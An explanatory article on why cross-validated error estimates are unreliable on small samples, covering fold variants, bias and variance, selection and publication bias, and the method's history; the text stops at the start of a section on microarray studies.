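# Why Cross-Validated Error Estimates Are Unreliable on Small Samples, and Why Repeating Cross-Validation Does Not Fix Them

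## What does cross-validation do, and which error is it meant to estimate?

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will do on new cases when no new cases are available. An analyst splits the dataset into parts, builds the model on all parts but one, and tests it on the part left out. The analyst repeats this until each part has been left out once, then averages the results to get the estimate. The method works with almost any kind of model and assumes little beyond a random sample, which largely explains why it is so common in statistics and machine learning.

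With a few dozen cases, and sometimes with a few hundred, a cross-validated error estimate can be far too high or far too low simply because of which cases happened to be in the sample. Analysts often respond by repeating cross-validation with many random splits and averaging the results. This largely removes the variation caused by the choice of splits, but not the variation caused by which cases were sampled.

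Small datasets are common. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that more than half of the most heavily used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public machine learning repository, hold fewer than 1,000 cases. Data are scarcest where a person has to label each case by hand, as in medical imaging.

### Classifiers, learners and the error on the training cases

A classifier is a rule that takes the measurements on a case and returns a category, such as "relapse" or "no relapse" for a patient. A learner is the procedure that produces such a rule from a set of cases with known categories, called the training set. The same learner will usually produce different classifiers from different training sets, so a statement about how good a learner is need not hold for a particular classifier it produced.

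The learner includes every step that uses the data. Suppose an analyst has 5,000 gene measurements per patient, keeps the ten genes that differ most between the two groups, then tries several settings of a fitting method and keeps the best. The learner here includes selecting the genes and choosing the settings, as well as the final fit.

A classifier's error rate is the share of cases it labels wrongly. The error rate that matters is the one on future cases. The usual assumption is that the cases in the dataset are independent draws from some population and that future cases will come from the same population. If a hospital later buys a different scanner, even careful analysis of the old images can't establish how the classifier will perform on the new ones.

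The easiest error estimate to compute is the training error, the classifier's error rate on the cases used to build it, but it is too low. *Improvements on Cross-Validation* (Efron and Tibshirani, 1997) attributes this to using the data twice, once to build the classifier and once to test it. Its extreme example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training case. Each training case is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is always zero, barring ties. If coin flips decide the labels, the measurements carry no information about them and the error rate on new cases is 50%, but the training error is still zero.

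One solution is to set some cases aside for testing. With 20 cases this is a problem, because the cases set aside can't be used for training. *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation* (Vanwinckelen and Blockeel, 2012) describes the usual alternative, which is to train the final classifier on the whole dataset and estimate its performance by cross-validation.

### K-fold cross-validation on 20 cases

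In this section, n is the number of cases, K is the number of folds and R is the number of complete runs of cross-validation. The example has n = 20 patients, 12 of whom recovered and 8 of whom relapsed, and K = 5.

1. Shuffle the patients and deal them into five folds of four.
2. Put fold 1 aside. Train the learner on the other 16 patients, from scratch, including any selection of measurements and any tuning.
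3. Use the resulting classifier to label the four patients in fold 1 and count the mistakes. Say there is one.
4. Do the same with fold 2 held out, then fold 3, and so on. Say the mistakes number 0, 2, 1 and 1.
5. Add up. Five mistakes in 20 patients give a cross-validation estimate of 25%.

Let e be 1 for a case if its held-out label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimate is the mean of e over the n cases. When the folds are of equal size, this equals the average of the K fold error rates.

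The procedure has trained five classifiers, but the analyst will normally discard them and use a sixth, trained on all 20 patients. No one has tested the sixth classifier, so the 25% is at best an indirect measurement of its error.

The five tests also reuse the same patients. Each patient is a test case once and a training case four times, and any two of the five training sets share 12 of their 16 patients. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, base their whole analysis on these two roles, because a single unusual patient affects the estimate both through the label it receives when tested and through the classifiers it helps to train.

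Analysts most often make mistakes in step 2. If someone picks the ten best genes using all 20 patients and only then starts cross-validating, the held-out patients have already influenced the classifier that will label them, and the estimate comes out too low. Tuning causes the same problem. Arlot and Celisse (2009) explain in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* that if an analyst tries many settings and reports the lowest cross-validation estimate, that number is also optimistic. The analyst can avoid this by treating the search for the best setting as part of the learner and cross-validating the whole procedure, so that the search starts afresh inside every training set.

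### The variants

A hold-out splits the data once into a training part and a test part, and the two never swap roles. With 16 patients for training and 4 for testing, the error estimate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

Leave-one-out cross-validation sets K equal to n. With 20 patients, each patient is a fold, and the learner runs 20 times, each time on the other 19. There is only one way to split 20 patients into 20 folds, so repeating the procedure gives the same estimate unless the learner uses random numbers.

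Repeated cross-validation runs K-fold cross-validation R times on the same dataset, reshuffling the cases before each run, and averages the results. Ten runs of 5-fold cross-validation require training 50 classifiers. Even a small dataset has many possible partitions, since 20 cases can be divided into five folds of four in about 2.5 billion ways.

Monte Carlo cross-validation draws each split into training and test cases at random, independently of the other splits, and averages the results. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, call it subsampling, and the software library scikit-learn implements it as ShuffleSplit. Unlike in K-fold cross-validation, the analyst can choose the number of splits and the size of the test part separately. However, the method uses cases unevenly. After five independent splits that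 each test 4 of 20 patients, any given patient has about a one in three chance of never having been a test case, while others have been test cases several times.

### Three errors that the estimate could be aimed at

The 25% could be an estimate of any of three quantities. Research papers often refer to "the" generalization error, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues observe that authors regularly propose confidence intervals for it without formally stating which quantity they mean. The error of a fixed classifier is the probability that it mislabels one new case drawn at random from the population.

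The **true error** is the error of the classifier trained on all n cases in the dataset. In the example, it is the error of the sixth classifier, and one could find it by having that classifier label a million new patients. It is a fixed number for a given dataset, but a different dataset would have led to a different number.

The **expected error** is the average of the true error over all datasets of size n that could be drawn from the population. If a very large number of hospitals each collected 20 patients from the same population and ran the same learner, each would get its own classifier with its own true error, and the expected error would be the average of those true errors. It depends on the learner, the population and n, but not on which 20 patients any one hospital collected.

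The **K-fold test error** is the average error of the K classifiers trained in one run of cross-validation. In the example, it would be the average error rate of the five discarded classifiers on the million patients. It depends on both the dataset and the partition into folds. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) gives the formal definition.

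Someone about to deploy a particular classifier wants its true error. A clinic with a finished relapse predictor gains little from knowing how well the learner does on average across other training sets. Someone comparing learners, for example to advise other hospitals on which method to adopt, wants the expected error, because those hospitals will train on their own patients. Eve and colleagues put most machine-learning research in the second group, since its papers make claims about learning algorithms and seldom about one trained predictor.

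The K-fold test error is of little practical interest in itself, because nobody uses the fold classifiers, but it is mathematically convenient. Cross-validation tests exactly those K classifiers on a limited number of cases, so the difference between its estimate and the K-fold test error averages zero, and theorems about that difference are easier to prove.

Cross-validation never tests the final classifier, which fits poorly with the common assumption that it estimates the true error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, the estimate is closer to the expected error than to the true error. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues consider the difference between the two errors negligible for many confidence intervals, but potentially substantial for very flexible learners, such as random forests (which average many decision trees), when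 each case has many measurements.

### Bias and variance

An estimator is a procedure that turns a dataset into a number, and cross-validation with a given learner, K and R is one. Its bias and variance describe the estimates it would produce if the whole study were repeated many times, with a new dataset and a new random partition each time. The bias is the average estimate minus the target, the quantity being estimated. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the error rate. When the target is a fixed number, as the expected error is, the average squared difference between estimate and target equals the squared bias plus the variance. The true error changes from one dataset to the next, so when it is the target, the bias is the average difference between the estimate and the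 true error for the same dataset.

Low bias does not make an estimate from a single dataset accurate. An estimator can be exactly right on average over a thousand studies and still be 15 percentage points too low in one of them.

Cross-validation is biased because the fold classifiers train on only n(K − 1)/K cases, 16 in the example, while the classifier of interest trains on all 20. Each held-out case is new to the classifier that labels it, so its chance of being mislabelled, averaged over datasets, is exactly the expected error at the smaller training size. Averaging over cases, folds and runs does not change this, even though the training sets overlap, because an average of unbiased estimates is unbiased whether or not they are independent. Cross-validation is therefore an unbiased estimator of the expected error for 16 cases, and its bias as an estimator of the expected error for 20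 is the difference between these two errors.

Most learners do better with more data, so this difference is usually positive and the estimate slightly pessimistic. Arlot and Celisse point out that this is not always so. A proof requires that the learner's expected error never rise as cases are added, which is not guaranteed for the nearest-neighbour rule.

The size of the bias depends on how steeply the learner's error is still falling at around n cases. The slope tends to be steep for small training sets, so small samples get the worst of it. A larger K brings the training size closer to n:

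| Folds (n = 20) | Cases in each training set |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 20 (leave-one-out) | 19 |

Extra runs do nothing here, since every run trains on sets of the same size.

The pessimistic bias is separate from the variance and, for small samples, generally the smaller problem. Suppose the learner's expected error is 30% with 20 training cases and 32% with 16, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Their root-mean-square error is then about 10.2 points, and removing the bias would reduce it only to 10. These figures are invented, but Bates and colleagues also found in simulations of linear regression that the bias was much smaller than the variance at the sample sizes they tried. They warn that the bias may be appreciable for learners that select a few relevant measurements from many, because such learners can behave quite differently when trained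 on a tenth fewer cases.

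## How strong or weak can a classifier look by luck alone?

An error estimate depends partly on which cases happen to be chosen, and the effect of this luck is easiest to measure when nothing else varies. Suppose an analyst tests a finished classifier on n new cases drawn independently from the population. Even under these ideal conditions, a small test can give a badly misleading estimate.

Most researchers who have studied the problem report accuracy, the share of cases labelled correctly, which is 100% minus the error rate.

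### A finished classifier on independent cases

Under these conditions each test case works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "correct" with probability p, the classifier's true accuracy. The number of correct labels then follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k correct labels in n cases is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. The standard deviation of the observed accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n).

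If a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% is tested on 40 cases, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) = 0.072, or about 7 percentage points. Scores of 63% and 77% are therefore ordinary, and about 4% of tests will give a score below 55% or above 83%.

A classifier that guesses by coin flip has a true accuracy of 50%, but it will score 65% or better on 40 cases about one time in 25. A score of 65% is 26 correct labels, and the binomial probabilities of 26 through 40 correct labels add up to 0.040.

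| Test cases | Standard deviation, true accuracy 70% | 95% range, true accuracy 70% | 95% range, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | 50–90% | 30–70% |
| 40 | 7.2 points | 55–83% | 35–65% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 61–79% | 40–60% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 67–73% | 47–53% |

The number of correct labels is always a whole number, so most of these ranges cover slightly more than 95% of tests. The ranges for the useful classifier and the coin overlap heavily with 20 or 40 cases and separate only at about 100.

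The spread shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. It also depends on the true accuracy p and is narrower for very accurate classifiers. At 90% accuracy and 100 cases, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. No other property of the classifier affects the spread, so it is the same for a large neural network and a one-line rule with the same true accuracy.

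### Why cross-validation is usually noisier

The binomial formula assumes that a mistake on one case carries no information about mistakes on the others. If the outcomes of two different cases have an average correlation of r, the variance of the observed accuracy becomes

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For a fixed classifier tested on independent cases, r is zero and the formula reduces to the binomial one. In cross-validation, r is usually a little above zero because the classifier changes with the training data. The training sets overlap, so a few unrepresentative patients can distort nearly all the fold classifiers and cause mistakes on many other patients.

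Even a very small r has a large effect, because each case is paired with n − 1 others. With 100 cases and r = 0.01, the last factor is 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about 2. The variance therefore roughly doubles, and the range of likely scores becomes about 1.4 times as wide.

The cases may also be dependent before anyone trains a classifier. Suppose the 40 test cases are brain scans of only 10 patients, four scans each. If the classifier is always right on all of a patient's scans or wrong on all of them, the test effectively has 10 cases, and the standard deviation at 70% accuracy is 14.5 points instead of 7.2. If the correlation between results on scans of the same patient is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 11.5 points. If scans of one patient are in both the training and the test part, the classifier can also learn to recognise the patient, which makes the estimate too optimistic as well as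 too noisy.

### Errors measured against a known accuracy

Simulation can show how far cross-validated accuracy is from true accuracy, because the true accuracy can be measured on newly generated cases. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017), a paper for brain-imaging researchers, simulated cases from two classes, each with normally distributed measurements. The learner was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest cases of each. Varoquaux adjusted the distance between the classes so that the classifier's accuracy was 75%. For each of 1,000 simulated datasets at each sample size, the paper compared the learner's cross-validated accuracy with the trained classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new cases.

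| Cases | Binomial range | Leave-one-out in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13 points | ±19 points |
| 100 | ±7 points | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±4 points | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | ±3 points |

These ranges cover the middle 90% of the errors, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they are narrower than 95% ranges would be. With 100 cases, averaging 50 random splits that each held out a fifth of the cases narrowed the range from ±10 points to ±8.

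Varoquaux also reran the simulation with the best possible classifier, fixed in advance with no training. The errors were similar, and the paper attributes them mainly to the sampling of test cases. The table suggests that retraining also contributes, since the leave-one-out spread is consistently about 1.4 times as wide as the binomial spread. An average correlation of 0.01 would produce that much widening at 100 cases.

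Real brain-imaging data gave errors at least as large. The true accuracy is unknown for these data, so Varoquaux and colleagues split each dataset in two, ran cross-validation on one half and checked the result on the other. For every form of cross-validation they used, the 5th percentile of the difference between the two accuracies was at least 10 percentage points below zero, and the 95th was at least 10 points above. Part of that difference is due to chance variation in the second half, which was no larger than the first. The simulation avoids this problem because it measures accuracy on 10,000 new cases, which gives a standard deviation of less than half a point.

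In a 2014 competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, entrants tried to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans. The organisers had data from 144 people and used 86 for training, 30 for a public test set and 28 for a private one. Each entry received a score on each test set, and Varoquaux found that the two scores typically differed by up to about 15 points in either direction. Luck affects both scores, so the error in either one is smaller than 15 points. Varoquaux halves the difference to estimate that error, but if the two errors were independent and equally large, dividing by √2 would be more accurate and would give about 11 points. However, all the entries were tested on the same 58 people, so the contest is closer to one observation of luck's effect than to many.

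Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, used brain scans of 1,868 people, half of them with major depression, which was enough data to separate the sources of luck. A linear support vector machine trained on most of these data told patients from healthy people with 61% accuracy. The researchers then imitated small studies by drawing 1,000 random samples at every size from 4 to 150 people and running leave-one-out cross-validation on each sample.

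With 20 people, the accuracy estimates ranged from 10% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and about 13% of the simulated studies reported an accuracy of 70% or more. With 100 people, the estimates ranged from 35% to 81%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and 2% of the studies reached 70%. Overestimates and underestimates were about equally common.

They also varied the training and test cases separately:

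- When they drew small training sets and tested every classifier on 300 other people, the standard deviation was 7 points with 20 training cases and 3 points with 100. These classifiers really did differ in quality.
- When they trained one classifier on 1,254 people and tested it on small samples, the standard deviation was 10 points with 20 test cases and 4 points with 100. The classifier was the same each time, so these differences came only from the test cases.

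The second pair of figures is close to the binomial values for 61% accuracy, which are 11 and 5 points. The observed figures are a little smaller, probably because the small test sets overlapped and all came from one pool of 300 people. In this dataset, at least, the shortage of test cases caused more of the trouble than the shortage of training cases.

### Choosing the best of several classifiers

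So far we have assumed that the analyst tries one learner and reports the result. In practice, analysts try several and tend to report the best. Noise can make any learner look better or worse than it is, but picking the best result favors learners that noise made look better, so the reported performance is biased toward optimism.

A coin-flipping classifier has a 4.0% chance of scoring at least 65% on 40 cases, so it falls short 96.0% of the time. If an analyst tries 20 useless classifiers and their results are independent, the chance that all of them fall short is 0.960^20, or 44%. The chance that at least one reaches 65% is therefore 56%. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

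| Useless classifiers tried | 20 cases | 40 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 51% | 19% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 94% | 56% | 3% |
| 50 | over 99% | 87% | 8% |

The independence assumption exaggerates the effect. Classifiers tried on one dataset are tested on the same cases and make many of the same predictions, so 20 variants amount to fewer than 20 independent attempts. But the table also assumes binomial noise, which tends to understate the effect because cross-validation is usually noisier. Measuring the actual effect requires experiments with real data and real variants.

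Varoquaux tested this on recordings of brain activity from a person looking at pictures of faces and places. Swapping the labels in every second session removed any consistent link between the recordings and the pictures, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Varoquaux then tried nearly 50 standard combinations of classifier, number of selected brain locations and amount of image smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the cross-validated accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the highest was 57%, and with four it was 71%. A researcher with four sessions and a free choice of pipeline could therefore have reported a strong result from data with no real signal. The data came from one person, whose attention may have drifted between sessions, so the exact percentages won't carry over to other datasets.

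Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, used microarray data from 62 colon samples and 102 prostate samples in two separate cancer datasets. Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. The researchers combined ten common classification methods with different ways of choosing genes and different settings, which gave 124 variants. They shuffled the labels 20 times so that the genes no longer predicted anything, ran 5-fold cross-validation on every variant, and recorded the lowest error for each shuffle.

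The median of the lowest errors was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data, compared with medians of 43% and 52% over all variants. In the colon data, 40 of the 62 samples were tumours, so a rule that always answers "tumour" would be wrong only 35% of the time. The best variant beat that rule by only about 4 points, though it beat a typical variant by 12 points. Most of the bias came from picking among the ten methods. Also picking the best settings increased it only moderately.

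Boulesteix and Strobl also kept the true labels, cut the datasets to between 60% and 95% of their original size, and again recorded the lowest of the 124 errors. Each learner should do worse with fewer cases, but the lowest error hardly moved, staying at about 12–13% for the colon data and 5–6% for the prostate data. Boulesteix and Strobl explain that smaller samples raise the errors but also spread them out more, which makes the lowest one lower. The two effects roughly cancelled, so an analyst who reported only the best variant would have had no sign that the smaller dataset gave weaker classifiers.

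People can select lucky results without acting in bad faith. An analyst might drop an approach after one disappointing cross-validation, try others, and stop when a score looks good. The same selection can happen across laboratories if 20 teams each try one method and only the successful ones write it up.

### Why reported accuracy falls as samples grow

Most classifiers become more accurate with more training cases, but in the published literature reported accuracy often falls as samples grow. Varoquaux combined several reviews of brain-imaging research into a set of 642 studies, with a median of 89 cases, and found that small studies typically reported higher accuracy than large ones. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, collected 55 studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people, with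 a median of 80 participants. The correlation between log sample size and reported accuracy was −0.70, so sample size accounted for about half of the variation in reported accuracy.

Selective publication could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose every learner in a field has a true accuracy of 60% at every sample size, and researchers publish only results significantly better than coin flipping at the usual 5% level. A small study has to clear a much higher bar to be significant:

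| Cases | Lowest accuracy that is significant | Share of studies that reach it | Average accuracy of those studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 13% | 78% |
| 40 | 65% | 32% | 69% |
| 100 | 59% | 62% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly all | 60% |

These binomial calculations assume that each study runs a single unbiased test. Someone who read only the published studies would see accuracy fall from 78% to 60%, even though the learners had not changed. Trying several classifiers per study would raise the 78% further.

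Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, turned this idea into a statistical model. The model assumes that the average true accuracy with n cases is A + αn^β, where α and β are negative, so accuracy rises towards a ceiling A as n grows. It then adds random noise and an upward bias from overfitting, both proportional to 1/√n, and assumes that a study is published only if its accuracy exceeds some threshold. Fitting the model to published accuracies gives an estimate of A, the best that classifiers in the field could achieve with plenty of data.

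The researchers compared these ceilings with large studies that appeared after the reviews they had used. The model did reasonably well in two of the three cases:

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated ceiling (95% interval) | Later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91%, with 85,721 cases |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80%, with 1,100 cases |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75%, with 1,026 cases |

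The autism estimate is still far too high. The fit is also limited as evidence about causes, because the model assumes that true accuracy rises with n and so attributes any decline to overfitting and selection, even if true accuracy fell.

Vabalas and colleagues stress a different source of inflated accuracy: selecting measurements or tuning settings on all the cases before cross-validating. On pure noise, where true accuracy is 50%, this practice gave accuracies well above 50%, most of all in small samples, and the bias was still visible with 1,000 cases. Selecting measurements this way inflated accuracy considerably more than tuning settings did. This bias isn't luck, but it too is larger in small samples and would produce the same downward trend.

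*Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* (Schnack and Kahn, 2016) offers a rival explanation, in which the high accuracies of small studies can be real. Among studies that diagnosed schizophrenia from brain scans, small ones reached 90% or more, but the highest accuracy fell steadily as studies got larger, to below 70% in those with more than 150 people per group. Researchers running a small study can be strict about whom they admit, for example by taking only patients of similar age at the same stage of illness who live near one hospital. For a large study, they have to relax their criteria and recruit over a wider area. The patients then differ more from each other, so a classifier has less of a common pattern to find.

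The argument uses d, a measure of how well a classifier separates patients from healthy people. It is the distance between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the scores are normally distributed, the accuracy is Φ(d/2), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below d/2. Suppose there are two kinds of patient, who share a fraction f of the brain differences that distinguish patients from healthy people. Training and testing on a mixture of the two kinds multiplies d by √((1 + f)/2). Training on one kind and testing on the other multiplies d by f.

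If a classifier is 85% accurate for one kind of patient, and two kinds have half their differences in common (f = 0.5), mixing them lowers accuracy by only about 3 points, to about 82%. Testing on the other kind lowers it to about 70%. Mixing in more kinds of patient would lower accuracy further, but heterogeneity alone could explain a fall from 90% to 70% only if patients varied a great deal. Schnack and Kahn accept that selective publication may also contribute.

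If the cause is heterogeneity, a classifier with a reported accuracy of 90% in a small study would do about as well on new patients who met the same strict criteria, but if the cause is luck and selection, it would do worse even on them. Testing the classifier at another hospital with different patients won't show which explanation is right, because accuracy would drop there under either one.

The evidence suggests that luck and selection play a large role in the high accuracies reported by small studies, but it doesn't rule out heterogeneity. Flint and colleagues drew their small samples at random from one large and varied group of patients, so the small samples weren't systematically more uniform, yet some still gave accuracies up to 95%. They also describe a 2018 competition in which 49 teams tried to recognise depression in the scans of 2,240 people. The teams reached 60–65% on a large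 independent test set, while many small studies had reported 80% or more. The experiment by Flint and colleagues shows that luck is enough to produce such scores, but it can't show how patients in those small studies were recruited.

A 2017 autism study, which Varoquaux cites, provides some evidence against heterogeneity as the main cause. Pooling brain scans from many sites improved the prediction of autism, even though autism varies greatly from person to person.

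Evidence from depression treatment points the other way. *Magnetic resonance imaging for individual prediction of treatment response*, a 2021 meta-analysis of studies that used brain scans to predict whether a treatment would work, found that larger studies performed worse. A search for results outside the ordinary journals turned up no sign of selective publication, but the statistical tests couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

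In the Parkinson's disease research covered by *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026), the correlation between sample size and accuracy was −0.38 among studies that relied on cross-validation and −0.01 among those that used a single hold-out. Neither patient variety nor luck explains this difference on its own, because larger groups of patients should be more varied under either method, and small hold-outs should also produce lucky results. The difference fits better with the mistakes Vabalas and colleagues describe, where the test cases influence the model during development. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because the overall correlation was weak (−0.22) and ranged from −0.39 for recordings of electrical brain activity to +0.18 for brain imaging.

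### How common small samples still are

Recent reviews have found small samples in many areas of medical machine learning. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Inertial Measurement Units in Medicine* (Smits Serena, Hinterwimmer and colleagues, 2025) covered 122 studies that used body-worn motion sensors, for example to monitor neurological disease. The median study had 50.5 participants, even though the review excluded studies with 20 or fewer. Cutting each person's recording into hundreds of short pieces gives a learner more training data, but the sample is still about 50 for predictions about new people.

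About 40% of the Alzheimer's disease studies in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2026) had fewer than 200 participants, and nearly 25% had fewer than 100. Of the 30 studies of patients with disorders of consciousness in *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness* (2026), 16 had fewer than 50 patients.

*Analysis of the sample size used in clinical MRI studies* reports a median sample of 226 among machine-learning studies published in one magnetic resonance imaging journal from 2020 to 2023. That is more than twice the median in Varoquaux's survey, but the two figures come from different kinds of research and don't establish a trend. Even with 226 independent test cases, the measured accuracy of a classifier whose true accuracy is 70% would have a 95% range of about 6 percentage points either way.

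Test sets of this size also appear outside medicine. Eve and colleagues list popular machine-learning datasets small enough for evaluation noise to matter, including 974 programming problems for testing code generation and 1,000 mathematical word problems. Researchers have cited the programming set more than 5,700 times. A model that solves 70% of such programming problems in general could score from about 67% to 73% on that set, so a lead of one or two points over another model may be due to chance.

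The exact margin depends on how often two models fail on the same cases. If they make nearly the same mistakes, much of the luck cancels out of the comparison. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this overlap in its analysis of papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. Among the classification papers with a separate test set, the median test set had 500 images, and a quarter had 98 or fewer. A typical gap in accuracy between methods was one percentage point.

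For each paper, the researchers estimated the probability that the winning method was not really better than the runner-up. They didn't have the papers' raw data, so they assumed a typical rate of agreement between models, taken from other datasets. Their conclusions held when they assumed higher or lower agreement. The probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers backed such a claim with a significance test.

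## When was the problem discovered?

Statisticians were criticising cross-validation for its high variance by 1978, about ten years after they began using it to estimate classification errors. The criticism reached a much wider audience in the early 2000s, when biologists started to build classifiers from thousands of gene measurements on a few dozen patients.

### A cure for optimism

Cross-validation grew out of a concern that training error is biased. In 1931 Selmer Larson pointed out that a regression formula predicts new data less well than it fits the data used to derive it. Users of discriminant analysis, a common classification method in the 1960s, faced the same problem. The method draws a boundary between groups using each group's average measurements and the spread around them, and with small samples its training error could be far too low.

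In 1968 Peter Lachenbruch and Ray Mickey compared several ways of estimating the error rate of discriminant rules and favoured leaving out one case at a time. For linear discriminant analysis, an algebraic shortcut gives all the leave-one-out classifiers from a single fit, so the method was practical even on the computers of the time. A year later the Soviet researchers Luntz and Brailovsky proved that the leave-one-out estimate from n cases is unbiased for the expected error of a rule trained on n − 1 cases.

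Mervyn Stone stated cross-validation as a general method in 1974, and Seymour Geisser did so independently in 1975. Stone distinguished between choosing a predictor and assessing the one chosen, and proposed a second layer of cross-validation to test the choice on held-out data. Geisser's version, which he called predictive sample reuse, allowed the analyst to leave out several cases at a time. Both were more interested in how to choose and assess predictors than in how far a single error estimate might be from the truth.

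### The first complaints about variance

In 1978 the statistician Ned Glick argued that leave-one-out's low bias comes with a large variance. In discriminant analysis, which Glick was studying, each case counts as either a full mistake or no mistake, so a case near the boundary can change the estimate by 1/n if the boundary moves slightly. Leaving a case out also shifts the boundary in a way that makes that case more likely to be misclassified, because its own group's average no longer includes it. Glick proposed a smoother count, in which a case near the boundary counts as about half a mistake and a case far on the wrong side counts as nearly a whole one.

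In an extreme case, leave-one-out can estimate an error of 100% when the true error is 50%. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, and a learner ignores the measurements and always predicts the more common label in its training set. Every classifier it produces has a true error of 50%. If a sample has 50 cases, 25 with each label, leaving out any case leaves 24 cases with its label and 25 with the other. The classifier therefore predicts the wrong label for every case left out.

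An exact tie occurs in 11% of such samples. Over all samples, the root-mean-square difference between the estimate and the true error is 18 percentage points, compared with 7 points if the analyst had tested the classifier on 50 new cases. Most learners are much more stable than this one, but the example shows that an almost unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a small independent test.

In *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, Efron (1983) described cross-validation as nearly unbiased, offered the bootstrap as a rival method, and showed that the two are closely related. The bootstrap imitates drawing new samples by resampling the data at hand. The analyst draws n cases at random from a dataset of n, putting each one back before the next draw, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. The learner trains on the drawn cases, and the analyst tests the classifier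 on the cases that were never drawn. Repeating this many times and averaging the results gives an error estimate.

The chance that a given case appears in the resampled training set is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 0.632 unless n is very small. The training set therefore contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and the resulting error estimate tends to be too high. The training error is too low, so Efron combined the two:

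0.632 × (average error on the cases left out) + 0.368 × (training error).

Efron reported that bootstrap estimators seemed to do considerably better than cross-validation in small samples. They average over many overlapping training sets, which smooths out some of the jumps in leave-one-out estimates, and Efron and Tibshirani later described them as smoothed versions of cross-validation. Their 1997 paper introduced a refined formula, the .632+ rule, which substantially outperformed cross-validation in a set of 24 simulation experiments. They also noticed that none of the methods they tried followed the true error closely from one sample to the next, so a higher estimate than usual was little evidence that the classifier was worse than usual.

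### How ten-fold cross-validation became the default

By the mid-1990s, researchers disagreed about which method of estimating error was best. Martin and Hirschberg (1996), in *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates I*, tried to explain why published claims about the methods' bias and precision sometimes conflicted. They compared the methods empirically and judged cross-validation with ten or more folds to be the best.

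The recommendation that machine-learning researchers usually cite comes from *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (Kohavi, 1995). Kohavi did more than half a million runs of two learners, C4.5, which builds a decision tree, and naive Bayes, which treats the measurements as independent within each class. He drew samples from larger real-world datasets, including records of breast tumours, mushrooms and vehicles, and used the remaining cases to measure the learners' true accuracy.

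Kohavi varied the number of folds, the number of bootstrap samples and whether the folds were stratified. In stratified cross-validation, each fold has roughly the same mix of classes as the whole dataset. If 12 recovered and 8 relapsed patients were split into five stratified folds of four, each fold would contain two or three recovered patients. Without stratification, a fold could by chance contain none.

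Using more folds reduced bias but increased variance. Kohavi concluded that ten-fold stratified cross-validation was the best method for model selection on datasets like those in the experiment, even when computing power allowed more folds.

Model selection, or picking the best of several learners, is easier in some ways than estimating the error of one. If cross-validation overestimates the error of two learners by 3 points each, it still ranks them correctly. The same is true if an unlucky sample affects both estimates equally. A method can therefore rank learners well on a small dataset while its error estimate for the best one is far off. Later users of ten-fold cross-validation often wanted the error rate itself.

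Kohavi also suggested that repeating stratified ten-fold cross-validation might work even better, because it would probably reduce the variance. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel pointed out in 2012 that Kohavi never tested this. They added that researchers often recommended repetition for the same reason, and that journal and conference reviewers sometimes insisted on it.

In 1998, Thomas Dietterich showed that common significance tests for comparing two learners by resampling a single dataset can far too often detect differences that do not exist. In 2004, Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of K-fold cross-validation for every population.

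### Thousands of genes and a few dozen patients

Microarrays made the problem urgent for biologists. Each patient needed a separate array, and studies typically had fewer than 100 patients. That was too few to set many aside for testing, so researchers used cross-validation instead.

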